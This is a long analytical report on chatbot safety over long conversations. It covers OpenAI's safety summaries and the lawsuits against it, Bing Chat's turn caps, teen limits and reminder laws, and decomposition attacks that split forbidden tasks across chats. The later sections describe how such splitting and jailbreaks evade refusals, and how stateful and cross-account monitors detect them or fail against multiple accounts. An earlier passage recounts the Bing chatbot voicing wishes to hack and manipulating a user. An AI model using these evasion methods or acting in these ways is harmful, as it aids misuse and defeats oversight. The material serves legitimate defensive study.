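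OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new training on warning signs that build up gradually. It also describes the safety summaries mentioned earlier, which are short notes about serious warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats for a limited time. OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations.

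OpenAI published the gains but not the original rates. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the size of a gain limits how high the original rate could have been. If safe responses rose by half, for example, the original rate was at most two thirds.

| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
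| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

Before these changes, ChatGPT must have failed to give the intended response at least a third of the time in OpenAI's long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the gains are in percentage points, it failed even more often. OpenAI chose these cases because they were difficult, and an unintended response isn't necessarily dangerous. The rate of over 95% reported in October 2025 could not have risen by half, so the May tests must have been harder, used a less safe model as the baseline, or measured something different. Comparing the two announcements therefore can't show how much safer long conversations became.

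OpenAI scored the summaries at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about suicidal intent could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious for several conversations, and a missing one would leave later chats as unprotected as they were without summaries. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

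At least one of the coordinated lawsuits concerns a death after the October 2025 update. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. According to Focal News, the suit alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. If the allegations are true, the earlier changes did not prevent this kind of failure. The safety summaries came a month after Mathias died, so his case is not evidence of how well they work.

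### The lawsuits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight suits were filed separately but coordinated, and that they share outside lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had brought similar claims in June, so courts in nine states may consider the same questions at the same time.

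Only some of the states' complaint is about long conversations. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that it encouraged delusions and paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Like the families, they object to ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion, which they say OpenAI used to increase engagement and make users dependent. Other claims concern the collection of children's data and AI agents that act against a user's wishes.

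OpenAI's reply is that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

Unlike a wrongful death suit, a claim that OpenAI misled the public depends largely on what the company said and knew, so a state might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The August 2025 statement could help either side, because it shows both that OpenAI knew its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and that it told the public.

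### Whether long use causes the harm

OpenAI has partly conceded that long conversations make unsafe replies more likely. This is easily confused with the claim that unsafe replies worsen users' condition, which OpenAI disputes in the Raine case.

Long transcripts alone would not show that ChatGPT's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. If each reply had a 1% chance of being unsafe at every point in a conversation, someone who sent five messages about a crisis would have a 5% chance of receiving at least one unsafe reply, and someone who sent 200 would have an 87% chance. Lawyers and journalists would therefore find mostly long conversations among the harmful cases.

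Distress probably also makes conversations longer. Someone who can't sleep, has stopped seeing friends or believes they have made a great discovery has more reason to keep typing, so months of heavy use before a crisis could be a symptom of it, a cause, or both. In Raine's case, OpenAI points to suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT. Earlier illness doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed, since a bad reply is most likely to hurt people already at risk. But it makes it very hard to judge from a single case how much the chatbot contributed.

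Transcripts give some evidence about cause that a count of hours would not, because they show what ChatGPT wrote and when, and whether the user repeated its ideas or acted on them. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT urged him to contact government agencies and gave him false assurances about a report he was trying to make at the time. The link between ChatGPT's replies and his beliefs is easier to see than the link between months of conversation and a suicide. But the transcripts can't show what would have happened that month without the chatbot.

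Few figures cover all users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week, 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports all three estimates. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. The estimates partly addressed a complaint by Psychiatric Times (2025) that AI companies did not carefully track or openly report harm. They show how many people might be exposed to a bad reply, but not how many received one, how long those people had been talking, or whether ChatGPT left them better or worse off.

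Because ChatGPT has so many users, the number of lawsuits is also limited evidence of its effect on suicide. Roughly nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it in their last weeks, and some of their chat logs would contain terrible replies. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 720 more deaths a year, far more than the 33 coordinated suits. An equal decrease would prevent as many deaths, but court filings would not show them.

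OpenAI could test whether conversation length weakens ChatGPT's safeguards. It could take real conversations with distressed users, as it did in its simulated deployments, and have the model answer the same late message twice, once with the full history and once with a short neutral summary of it. If the replies were less safe with the full history, the accumulated conversation would be part of the cause, not just the kind of person who has long conversations.

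Measuring the effect on people would take a much larger study. OpenAI could introduce a new safeguard to a random half of its users first and compare outcomes in the two groups. The study would need about 17 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in suicides over a year, at the usual standard of statistical significance. OpenAI has enough users for that, but presumably has no routine way of finding out when one of them dies.

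## Caps on conversation length, from Bing Chat to companion chatbots

A company can respond to the risks of long conversations by capping their length. Microsoft did this in February 2023, less than two weeks after it opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Later measures mostly concern teenagers and companion chatbots, and are based on hours instead of turns.

### Bing Chat's five-turn limit

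People testing the Bing chatbot soon published odd conversations with it. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes one with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The chatbot reportedly wrote that it wanted to hack into computers and spread misinformation, declared its love for Roose and tried to persuade him that he was unhappily married. Another user could not convince it that the year was 2023, and it told them they had "not been a good user".

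*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's blog post about the first week of testing, linked the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft thought that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the tone of the user's messages. It expected most people never to see the change of tone, because it took a lot of prompting. In both explanations the accumulated conversation is the cause, as it later was in Salmani and Lewis's account of their open models, but Microsoft gave no measurements to support them.

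On 17 February, Microsoft capped Bing Chat at five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the context and start a new topic. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If the other 99% averaged six messages each, however, that 1% would contain about 8% or more of all messages.

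The cap was a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble, so it cut off many conversations that were probably fine. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. It said a "handful of cases" had prompted the cap, and that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions.

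Further increases followed. The table combines Microsoft's announcements with two later Windows Central reports, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. It leaves out any steps in between.

| Limits in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Full-length sessions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cap, 17 February | 5 | 50 | 10 |
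| First increase, days later | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| Later increase | 10 | 120 | 12 |
| Next increase | 15 | 150 | 10 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | 10 |

By June, a session could be twice as long as those that first caused concern. Either the model had improved or Microsoft had decided that a more useful product was worth some strange replies. In its announcements, Microsoft never reported how often strange replies occurred at any of these limits, so outsiders can't tell how much the cap helped.

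### What a turn cap limits

A session cap limits how many earlier turns can influence a reply, but not how many conversations someone starts. Under Bing's first limits, a user could have ten full-length sessions a day, or 50 sessions of one turn each.

How much the cap helps depends on whether replies get less safe as a conversation gets longer. Suppose the chance of an unsafe reply is 0.1% in each of the first five turns and 1% in every later turn. One 50-turn conversation would then have a 37% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply, compared with 4.9% across ten five-turn conversations. If the chance stayed at 0.1% in every turn, the cap would not help, because both figures would be 4.9%.

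A cap does less against a user who keeps pursuing a forbidden request. The averages in Salmani and Lewis's experiment roughly fit a model in which unsafe replies tend to persist once they start. In that model, one conversation of 50 replies would contain about 32 unsafe ones, while ten conversations of five replies each would contain about 14 in total. Splitting the conversation more than halves the number of unsafe replies, but the chance of at least one is over 99.9% in both cases. A steep decline can also happen within five turns, as in Liu and colleagues' three-turn medical tests.

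Only the daily limit affects someone who repeats the same request in a new session each time. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 40% after 50 attempts and 95% after 300, the daily number Bing allowed by June. A second account would double the number of attempts allowed per day.

Clearing the context removes whatever was pushing the model towards a bad reply, but it also removes information that a safeguard could use. A user might mention suicidal thoughts in the third turn, reach the cap in the fifth and start the next session by asking about medicine doses. The new context would contain only that question, which would look ordinary on its own.

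Many newer chatbots carry memory across sessions, which weakens the reset from starting a new conversation. If saved notes had recorded Allan Brooks's supposed discoveries as real, each new session would have started from the same delusion. A developer could instead clear the conversation and keep only the warning signs. OpenAI's safety summaries preserve such signs, although ChatGPT can also refer to past conversations in other ways.

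### Ending a conversation because of its content

Bing's cap applied to all conversations regardless of their content. In August 2025, Anthropic took a more selective approach by letting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer apps. The models were to do this only as a last resort, when a user persisted with abusive or harmful requests after several attempts at redirection. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case the welfare of AI models matters, but noted that it was also relevant to safeguards.

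When Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send any more messages in it but can start another immediately. Like Bing's cap, the feature therefore does little to stop repeated attempts. It also depends on the model's judgement late in a difficult conversation, when it may be least reliable. A separate classifier that hasn't taken part in the conversation could decide whether to end it, though it would also make mistakes.

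Anthropic instructed Claude not to end conversations with people who might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Adam Raine's parents, by contrast, object that OpenAI removed a rule that made ChatGPT end conversations about suicide. A chatbot can harm someone in a crisis either by continuing to talk or by stopping abruptly. As a compromise, it could stop the open-ended discussion but keep the session open to provide crisis information and help the user reach a person.

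### Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers

Character.AI lets people chat with artificial characters, some based on celebrities or given roles such as girlfriend or therapist. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, the company at first addressed excessive use by giving all users a reminder after an hour of chat. Fortune (2025) reports that in October 2025 Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit.

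Character.AI's two-hour limit is loose compared with Bing's. At one exchange a minute, it allows 120 turns, more than twice the length of Salmani and Lewis's longest conversations. But Character.AI was responding to a different concern. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company referred to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the concern is dependence, there would still be a case for a time limit even if a filter blocked every harmful reply.

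SiliconANGLE put the number of people affected by the ban at about two million, or 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that some might harm themselves when they lose access. Halpern asked the state to issue a public service announcement. Character.AI replied that it was phasing in the ban, had consulted experts on teenagers' online safety, and had given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

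Halpern's concern was reasonable, because if one in 10,000 of those teenagers reacted dangerously, 200 would be at risk. But it is a better reason to withdraw the service carefully than to leave it as it was. If losing a chatbot can put a teenager in danger, that teenager already depends on it too much, and another year of use might deepen that dependence.

The ban also depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes questions about the company's age checks and about wider harms from chatbots. A 16-year-old who passes as an adult keeps full access, as does a vulnerable 19-year-old.

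### Reminders required by law

New York, California and China require companion chatbots to interrupt long sessions with a reminder. Their rules differ in whom they cover and what the reminder must contain.

| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Who must get it | All users | Users the operator knows are minors | All users |
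| When | At the start, then at least every three hours | At least every three hours | After every two hours of continuous use |
| Message | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human | Pay attention to how long you have used the service |

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires the opening notice no more than once a day and does not require a reminder to take a break. The governor's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, nonetheless lists the notification requirement under the heading "Interrupt extended use". The state's attorney general enforces the requirement.

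The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must tell adults that they are talking to a machine only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and they don't have to remind adults to take breaks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

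From July 2027, operators in California must report each year on how they handle suicidal users and how often they referred people to crisis services. The law limits these reports to the information it lists, which doesn't include session length or break reminders, so the state won't learn from them whether anyone took a break.

China's rules cover services that imitate a person's character and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, educational tools and similar services that don't provide it. That boundary may be hard to draw when someone uses the same chatbot for both purposes. Adam Raine reportedly began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it.

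China's rules on AI companion services require the two-hour reminder for any continuous use, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. A separate duty requires prominent reminders to users who show signs of dependence that an AI wrote what they are reading. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence or addiction.

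The state news agency Xinhua (2026) says the rules require platforms to "limit excessive use". For adults, though, the rules themselves require reminders but set no maximum time. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and must provide a special mode for them that allows time limits. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind.

Two other duties in the Chinese rules may matter more than the reminder. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. If a user is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Bing's cap only counted turns, so it could not respond to either situation.

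China's regulators will also have better information than California's. Providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has been hurt, but regulators can order a service to close if its provider refuses to fix violations or the case is serious.

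Singer and Sheehan (2026) analysed the draft of these rules and see them as a move beyond China's early focus on controlling content, towards addressing a broader range of social risks.

### Whether limits and reminders help

So far there is little direct evidence that any of these measures reduces harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) analyzes SB 300, a bill that would tighten SB 243's rules on sexual material. Industry groups including TechNet opposed the bill in January 2026, partly because there had not yet been a chance to see how SB 243 worked in practice. That is a fair reason for caution about new duties, but it also means nobody could say the existing ones were enough.

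A supporter of the bill cited research by MIT and OpenAI that found a correlation between heavy use of ChatGPT and loneliness, emotional dependence and reduced socialising. But the correlation may exist because lonely people use chatbots more.

The argument for reminders is mainly psychological. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, but argues that they start to treat it as human anyway and that an interruption disrupts the growing attachment. On this view, a reminder can help even if it tells users nothing new. The argument applies less well to someone like Brooks, whose delusion was about a discovery and didn't depend on thinking that ChatGPT was a person. California's advice to take a break might have suited Brooks better, but companies don't have to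 give it to adults.

Timing is another weakness. At one exchange a minute, a three-hour reminder arrives after 180 turns, whereas the safe-response rate in Salmani and Lewis's tests roughly halved within six replies. Someone who chats for two and a half hours every evening would never see the reminder. The reminder also leaves the context intact, so if a user dismisses it and continues, the earlier messages still influence the next reply. These rules may reduce time spent chatting or attachment, but they are unlikely to do much to keep refusals from weakening.

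Companies could fairly easily test how reminders affect time spent. The American laws set only a maximum interval between reminders, so an operator could randomly assign users to get one every hour or every three hours. Suppose 10% of users continue for another half hour after the first hour, and the earlier reminder cuts this to 9%. A study would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than a study of suicides would need, though a shorter session is only an indirect sign of less harm.

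Limits also inconvenience ordinary users. Bing's testers wanted longer chats so that they could search more effectively, and Microsoft responded by raising the cap while it worked on the model. Lawmakers have found it easier to require reminders than cut-offs, presumably because a reminder interrupts a user for only a few seconds.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a broader objection when he vetoed AB 1064 in 2025. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom wrote that it might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI altogether, when they needed to learn to use it safely. The probability calculations support part of this objection, because a chatbot that generates open-ended text will almost always have some small chance of giving a harmful reply. A strict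 reading of "not foreseeably capable" might therefore exclude all of them.

Newsom has since accepted tighter limits, signing a set of bills in September 2026 to protect children online, including by limiting chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Not everyone supports the new rules (Washenko, 2026, *CA governor signs 'landmark' laws on youth use of social media*). California adopted them about ten months before the first reports under SB 243 are due.

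### Interfaces without open-ended chat

After ending open-ended chat for minors, Character.AI planned to let them make videos, stories and streams with its characters. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar change across much of the AI industry. They want more tools that do one kind of task, take defined inputs and produce outputs that users can inspect. People would control these tools through sliders, structured queries or interactive simulations, with natural language as an option.

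Ghosh and colleagues' argument is mostly about users' control over the technology. A chatbot usually gives one confident answer without showing the alternatives, and its conversational manner encourages people to trust it as they would a competent person. They think that people who use a tool for a specific step still define the problem and judge the result themselves. They also claim that systems without a conversational interface avoid the harms of that interface entirely.

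The same design would reduce the risk from repeated requests and long conversations. One of the two requests in Salmani and Lewis's experiment concerned medication doses. A calculator could ask for the drug and the patient's age and weight, then look up the dose in a table approved by pharmacists. It would have no earlier turns to influence the result, and the same entries would return the same dose even after a thousand requests. A user could still enter a false weight, but couldn't change the result by arguing.

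Much of that benefit comes from the fixed table. If the form sent its contents to a language model and displayed whatever the model wrote, each click would produce another random sample with its own chance of failure. A free-text box would also let users reword their requests. Removing the chat window prevents long conversations, but users can still try repeatedly unless the developer also restricts what they can enter and what the tool can return.

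A tool limited to a narrow task is still unsafe if the task is harmful. Ghosh and colleagues describe websites where people upload photographs of others and receive fake nude images. They present these sites as a consequence of AI chatbots making such images easy to produce, but the sites work without any conversation, so a turn limit or break reminder would not prevent the abuse they were built for.

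Some uses also need conversation. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it benefits language learners, people with certain disabilities and others who struggle with traditional interfaces, and they object to chat as the dominant design, not to chat itself. A lonely person who wants someone to talk to won't get much from a form. Specialised tools could handle questions about doses or legal deadlines relatively easily, but Brooks spent weeks in a different kind of conversation.

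## Harmful tasks split across separate chats

A user can avoid a cap on conversation length by dividing a forbidden task into steps, asking about each step in a new chat, and combining the answers outside the chatbot. If each request looks harmless, a safeguard that judges one chat at a time has no basis for blocking any of them.

Splitting a harmful project across chats works because such projects consist largely of ordinary tasks. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as many honest applicants do, and never told the model their overall plan, which was the only dishonest part.

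Researchers call this a decomposition attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents and a program that splits each one into three to nine smaller tasks (six on average) meant to look harmless.

A better classifier for single requests can't fully solve the problem. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a harmless user may want exactly the same thing as an attacker. Blocking the request turns away the harmless user, and allowing it gives the attacker a piece of the task. A stateful defence can at least judge the pattern of a user's accumulated requests.

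### A cyber-espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real campaign that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

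The attackers gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks without explaining their purpose. They also claimed the work was defensive security testing, so the case doesn't show how well splitting the tasks would have worked on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. No person types that fast, so the pace was a warning sign, but only to someone looking at many requests together. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Looking across sessions helped, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

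### How much splitting helps an attacker

To measure how much a well-guarded model helps an attacker who splits a task, Brown and colleagues needed questions that the guarded model would refuse if asked directly and that the attacker couldn't already answer with a weaker, unguarded model. They had GPT-4.1 write more dangerous versions of questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, then filtered the results in three steps.

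| Step | Condition for keeping a question | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4,800 |
| Answerable | Three strong models that were willing to answer all agreed | 4,042 |
| Refused | Safety-trained Claude models (3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet) declined | 1,227 |
| Hard | Two weaker open models were wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The 50 remaining questions are all about biology. The "correct" answer to each is the one the three strong models agreed on, so a few of these answers may be wrong.

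"Uplift" is the extra success an attacker gets from the strong model:

uplift = share correct with the strong model's help − share correct with the weak model alone

In the main experiment, the weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It split each question into simpler ones, sent them to the strong model separately, and used the replies to choose an answer. The table compares this with asking directly and with the most successful of four jailbreak methods. Every attack could send the strong model at most 12 requests per question.

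| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Task split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting made the biggest difference for GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. An earlier version of the splitting method scored 45.3% on GPT-5. For the Claude models and Gemini, the best jailbreak did at least as well as splitting, so the main advantage of splitting was that it was hard to detect.

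GPT-5's uplift is smaller than the rise from 1.3% to 50.6%. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model that refuses nearly every question scores far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The better baseline is the weak model alone, which scored close to guessing. If it scored 25%, the uplift was about 26 percentage points, roughly half the rise. An attacker who knew the answers to a third of the questions and guessed the rest would also score about 50%. That much knowledge is still worrying, but it is far less than making a weapon requires. The test had only 50 questions, so a different set of equal difficulty could easily have changed the score by ten percentage points.

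GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, so splitting often failed to make them look harmless enough to answer. Splitting also lowered accuracy on questions that a strong model would answer directly. The advantage of splitting therefore comes from avoiding refusals, not from using more computation on each question.

Uplift depends on which model the attacker already has. When Brown and colleagues replaced the small model with Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, it scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help. Llama-3.1-405B rose from 34% alone to 71% with help, partly because it refused many questions when asked directly. As open models improve, a guarded model will be able to help them with fewer questions, so its safeguards will prevent less harm. The gains were also smaller on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, which most models refused less often.

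### Judging the user instead of the request

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a defender could detect the split questions. Their detectors had to distinguish the pieces of refused questions from the pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which leading models nearly always answer. Both kinds of question concern hazardous subjects, so telling them apart is much harder than telling an attack from a harmless request, such as one for a recipe.

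They measured performance with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always scores the harmful request higher has an AUC of 1.

The Llama Guard 3 classifier scored 0.60 on single requests from split tasks, only a little better than guessing. Training it on a fifth of the test material raised the score to 0.76. On jailbreaks, it scored 0.71 before training and 0.89 after, which fits the idea that a single exchange is more likely to look suspicious in a jailbreak than in a split task.

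The proposed defence adds a short memory for each user:

1. A classifier gives every request a suspicion score.
2. The system keeps the user's most suspicious requests, up to 30, from all of that user's sessions.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored requests together and labels the user as harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is "harmful", the system refuses the user's later requests.

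Keeping the most suspicious requests preserves an early warning sign that a record of only the latest 30 would lose. The researchers tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests each.

| Model that judges | AUC, one request at a time | AUC, by user |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse on single requests but gained much more from reading them together. This is plausible because a small classifier may recognise suspicious wording without being able to work out what a set of biology questions could add up to. Detection weakens when harmful requests make up only a small share of a user's traffic.

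Stateful defences are older than today's chatbots. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed one for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by making many small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. Their system kept a history of past queries and looked for sequences that resembled this kind of attack. They also showed that attackers could adapt to the defence.

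*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reported that this detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) later derived upper limits on how much such a defence can detect at a given rate of false alarms. Chatbots face both problems, and a harmful project is harder to recognise than a series of nearly identical pictures.

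### When almost every user is harmless

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare malicious users are, and an AUC does not measure it. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million users, it would flag 90 of the 100 malicious users and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags would be correct, fewer than one in 100.

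In general, if r is the share of users who are malicious, d the share of those whom the detector catches, and f the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

The table keeps detection at 90%.

| Malicious users | Correct flags at 1% false alarms | Correct flags at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
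| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Test results can hide this problem because researchers usually include many attacks in their tests. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) reports that a detector for attacks spread over several turns caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). These rates are very close to those in the example, and 81.5% of the detector's flags were correct. But about one in 18 test conversations was an attack. If only one in 10,000 had been, about 0.8% of the flags would have been correct at the same rates.

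The example also overstates the performance of the defence tested by Brown and colleagues. If suspicion scores for harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.86 would mean that catching 90% of harmful users required flagging about 40% of harmless ones. Limiting false alarms to 1% would reduce detection to about 21%. Achieving both 90% detection and 1% false alarms would require an AUC of about 0.995.

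Their own results support this. When they set the user-level defence to catch 90% of harmful cases, 81% to 87% of its flags were wrong. These figures are shares of all flags, because each equals 1 minus the share of correct flags. Their table labels them as false-positive rates, which would be shares of harmless users.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms, just as repeated attempts produce more harmful replies. If a weekly check had an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless user, 41% of them would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the false alarms would fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security researchers. Some of the people with the best reasons to ask would then be flagged repeatedly, while most users would never notice the system.

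A second check can help a lot. If another detector with the same accuracy reviewed the 10,089 flags and made independent mistakes, it would still flag 81 malicious users and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the two detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes, since both would react to the same biology questions. Human reviewers might do better, but they would need about 1,700 hours to review the first round of flags at ten minutes per case.

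Axelsson described this base-rate problem for computer intrusion detection in 2000, in a paper that Sun and colleagues cite. Flags can still be useful. In the example, a flagged user is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as a randomly chosen one, which could justify a closer look but not an automatic ban.

### Users with several accounts

A memory for each user works only if the company knows which requests come from the same user. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use several accounts. They argue that setting up accounts takes effort, may require new payment or verification details, and can create unusual patterns that a company could detect. (The time that bans cost an attacker is the basis of a safety argument discussed later.)

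In a follow-up, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) looked for related requests across accounts. They first built a test attack in which an open model, gpt-oss-120b, directed GPT-5.2 agents that were each given only part of the task. On a set of hard security exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none on its own but 37% to 40% when it directed the agents. An ordinary monitor, which read one agent's work at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

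Their new monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. It then groups requests with similar meanings, even if they came from different accounts. When a group collects enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. This last step is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

| Harmless traffic compared with attack traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
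|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 10 times as much | One at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 times as much | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 times as much | One at a time | 55% | 1.5% |

The new monitor did better in both settings and caught attacks about 30% earlier. But even with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the share of attacks is far higher than a popular chatbot is likely to receive. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a refusal rate of 1.5% affects about 400 harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

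Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who search for a jailbreak tend to reuse similar attempts in different sessions. A defence against split tasks could therefore also help against the repeated attempts described in earlier sections, which raise attackers' success rates.

Sun and colleagues are much more pessimistic about attackers whose accounts a company cannot link. Suppose a company receives requests from three accounts, each for one part of a harmful task. The accounts might belong to three strangers who each have an innocent use for their part, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, a monitor that relies on them can't tell the cases apart. A more intelligent monitor wouldn't help, because the missing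 information is what happens to the answers after they leave the service.

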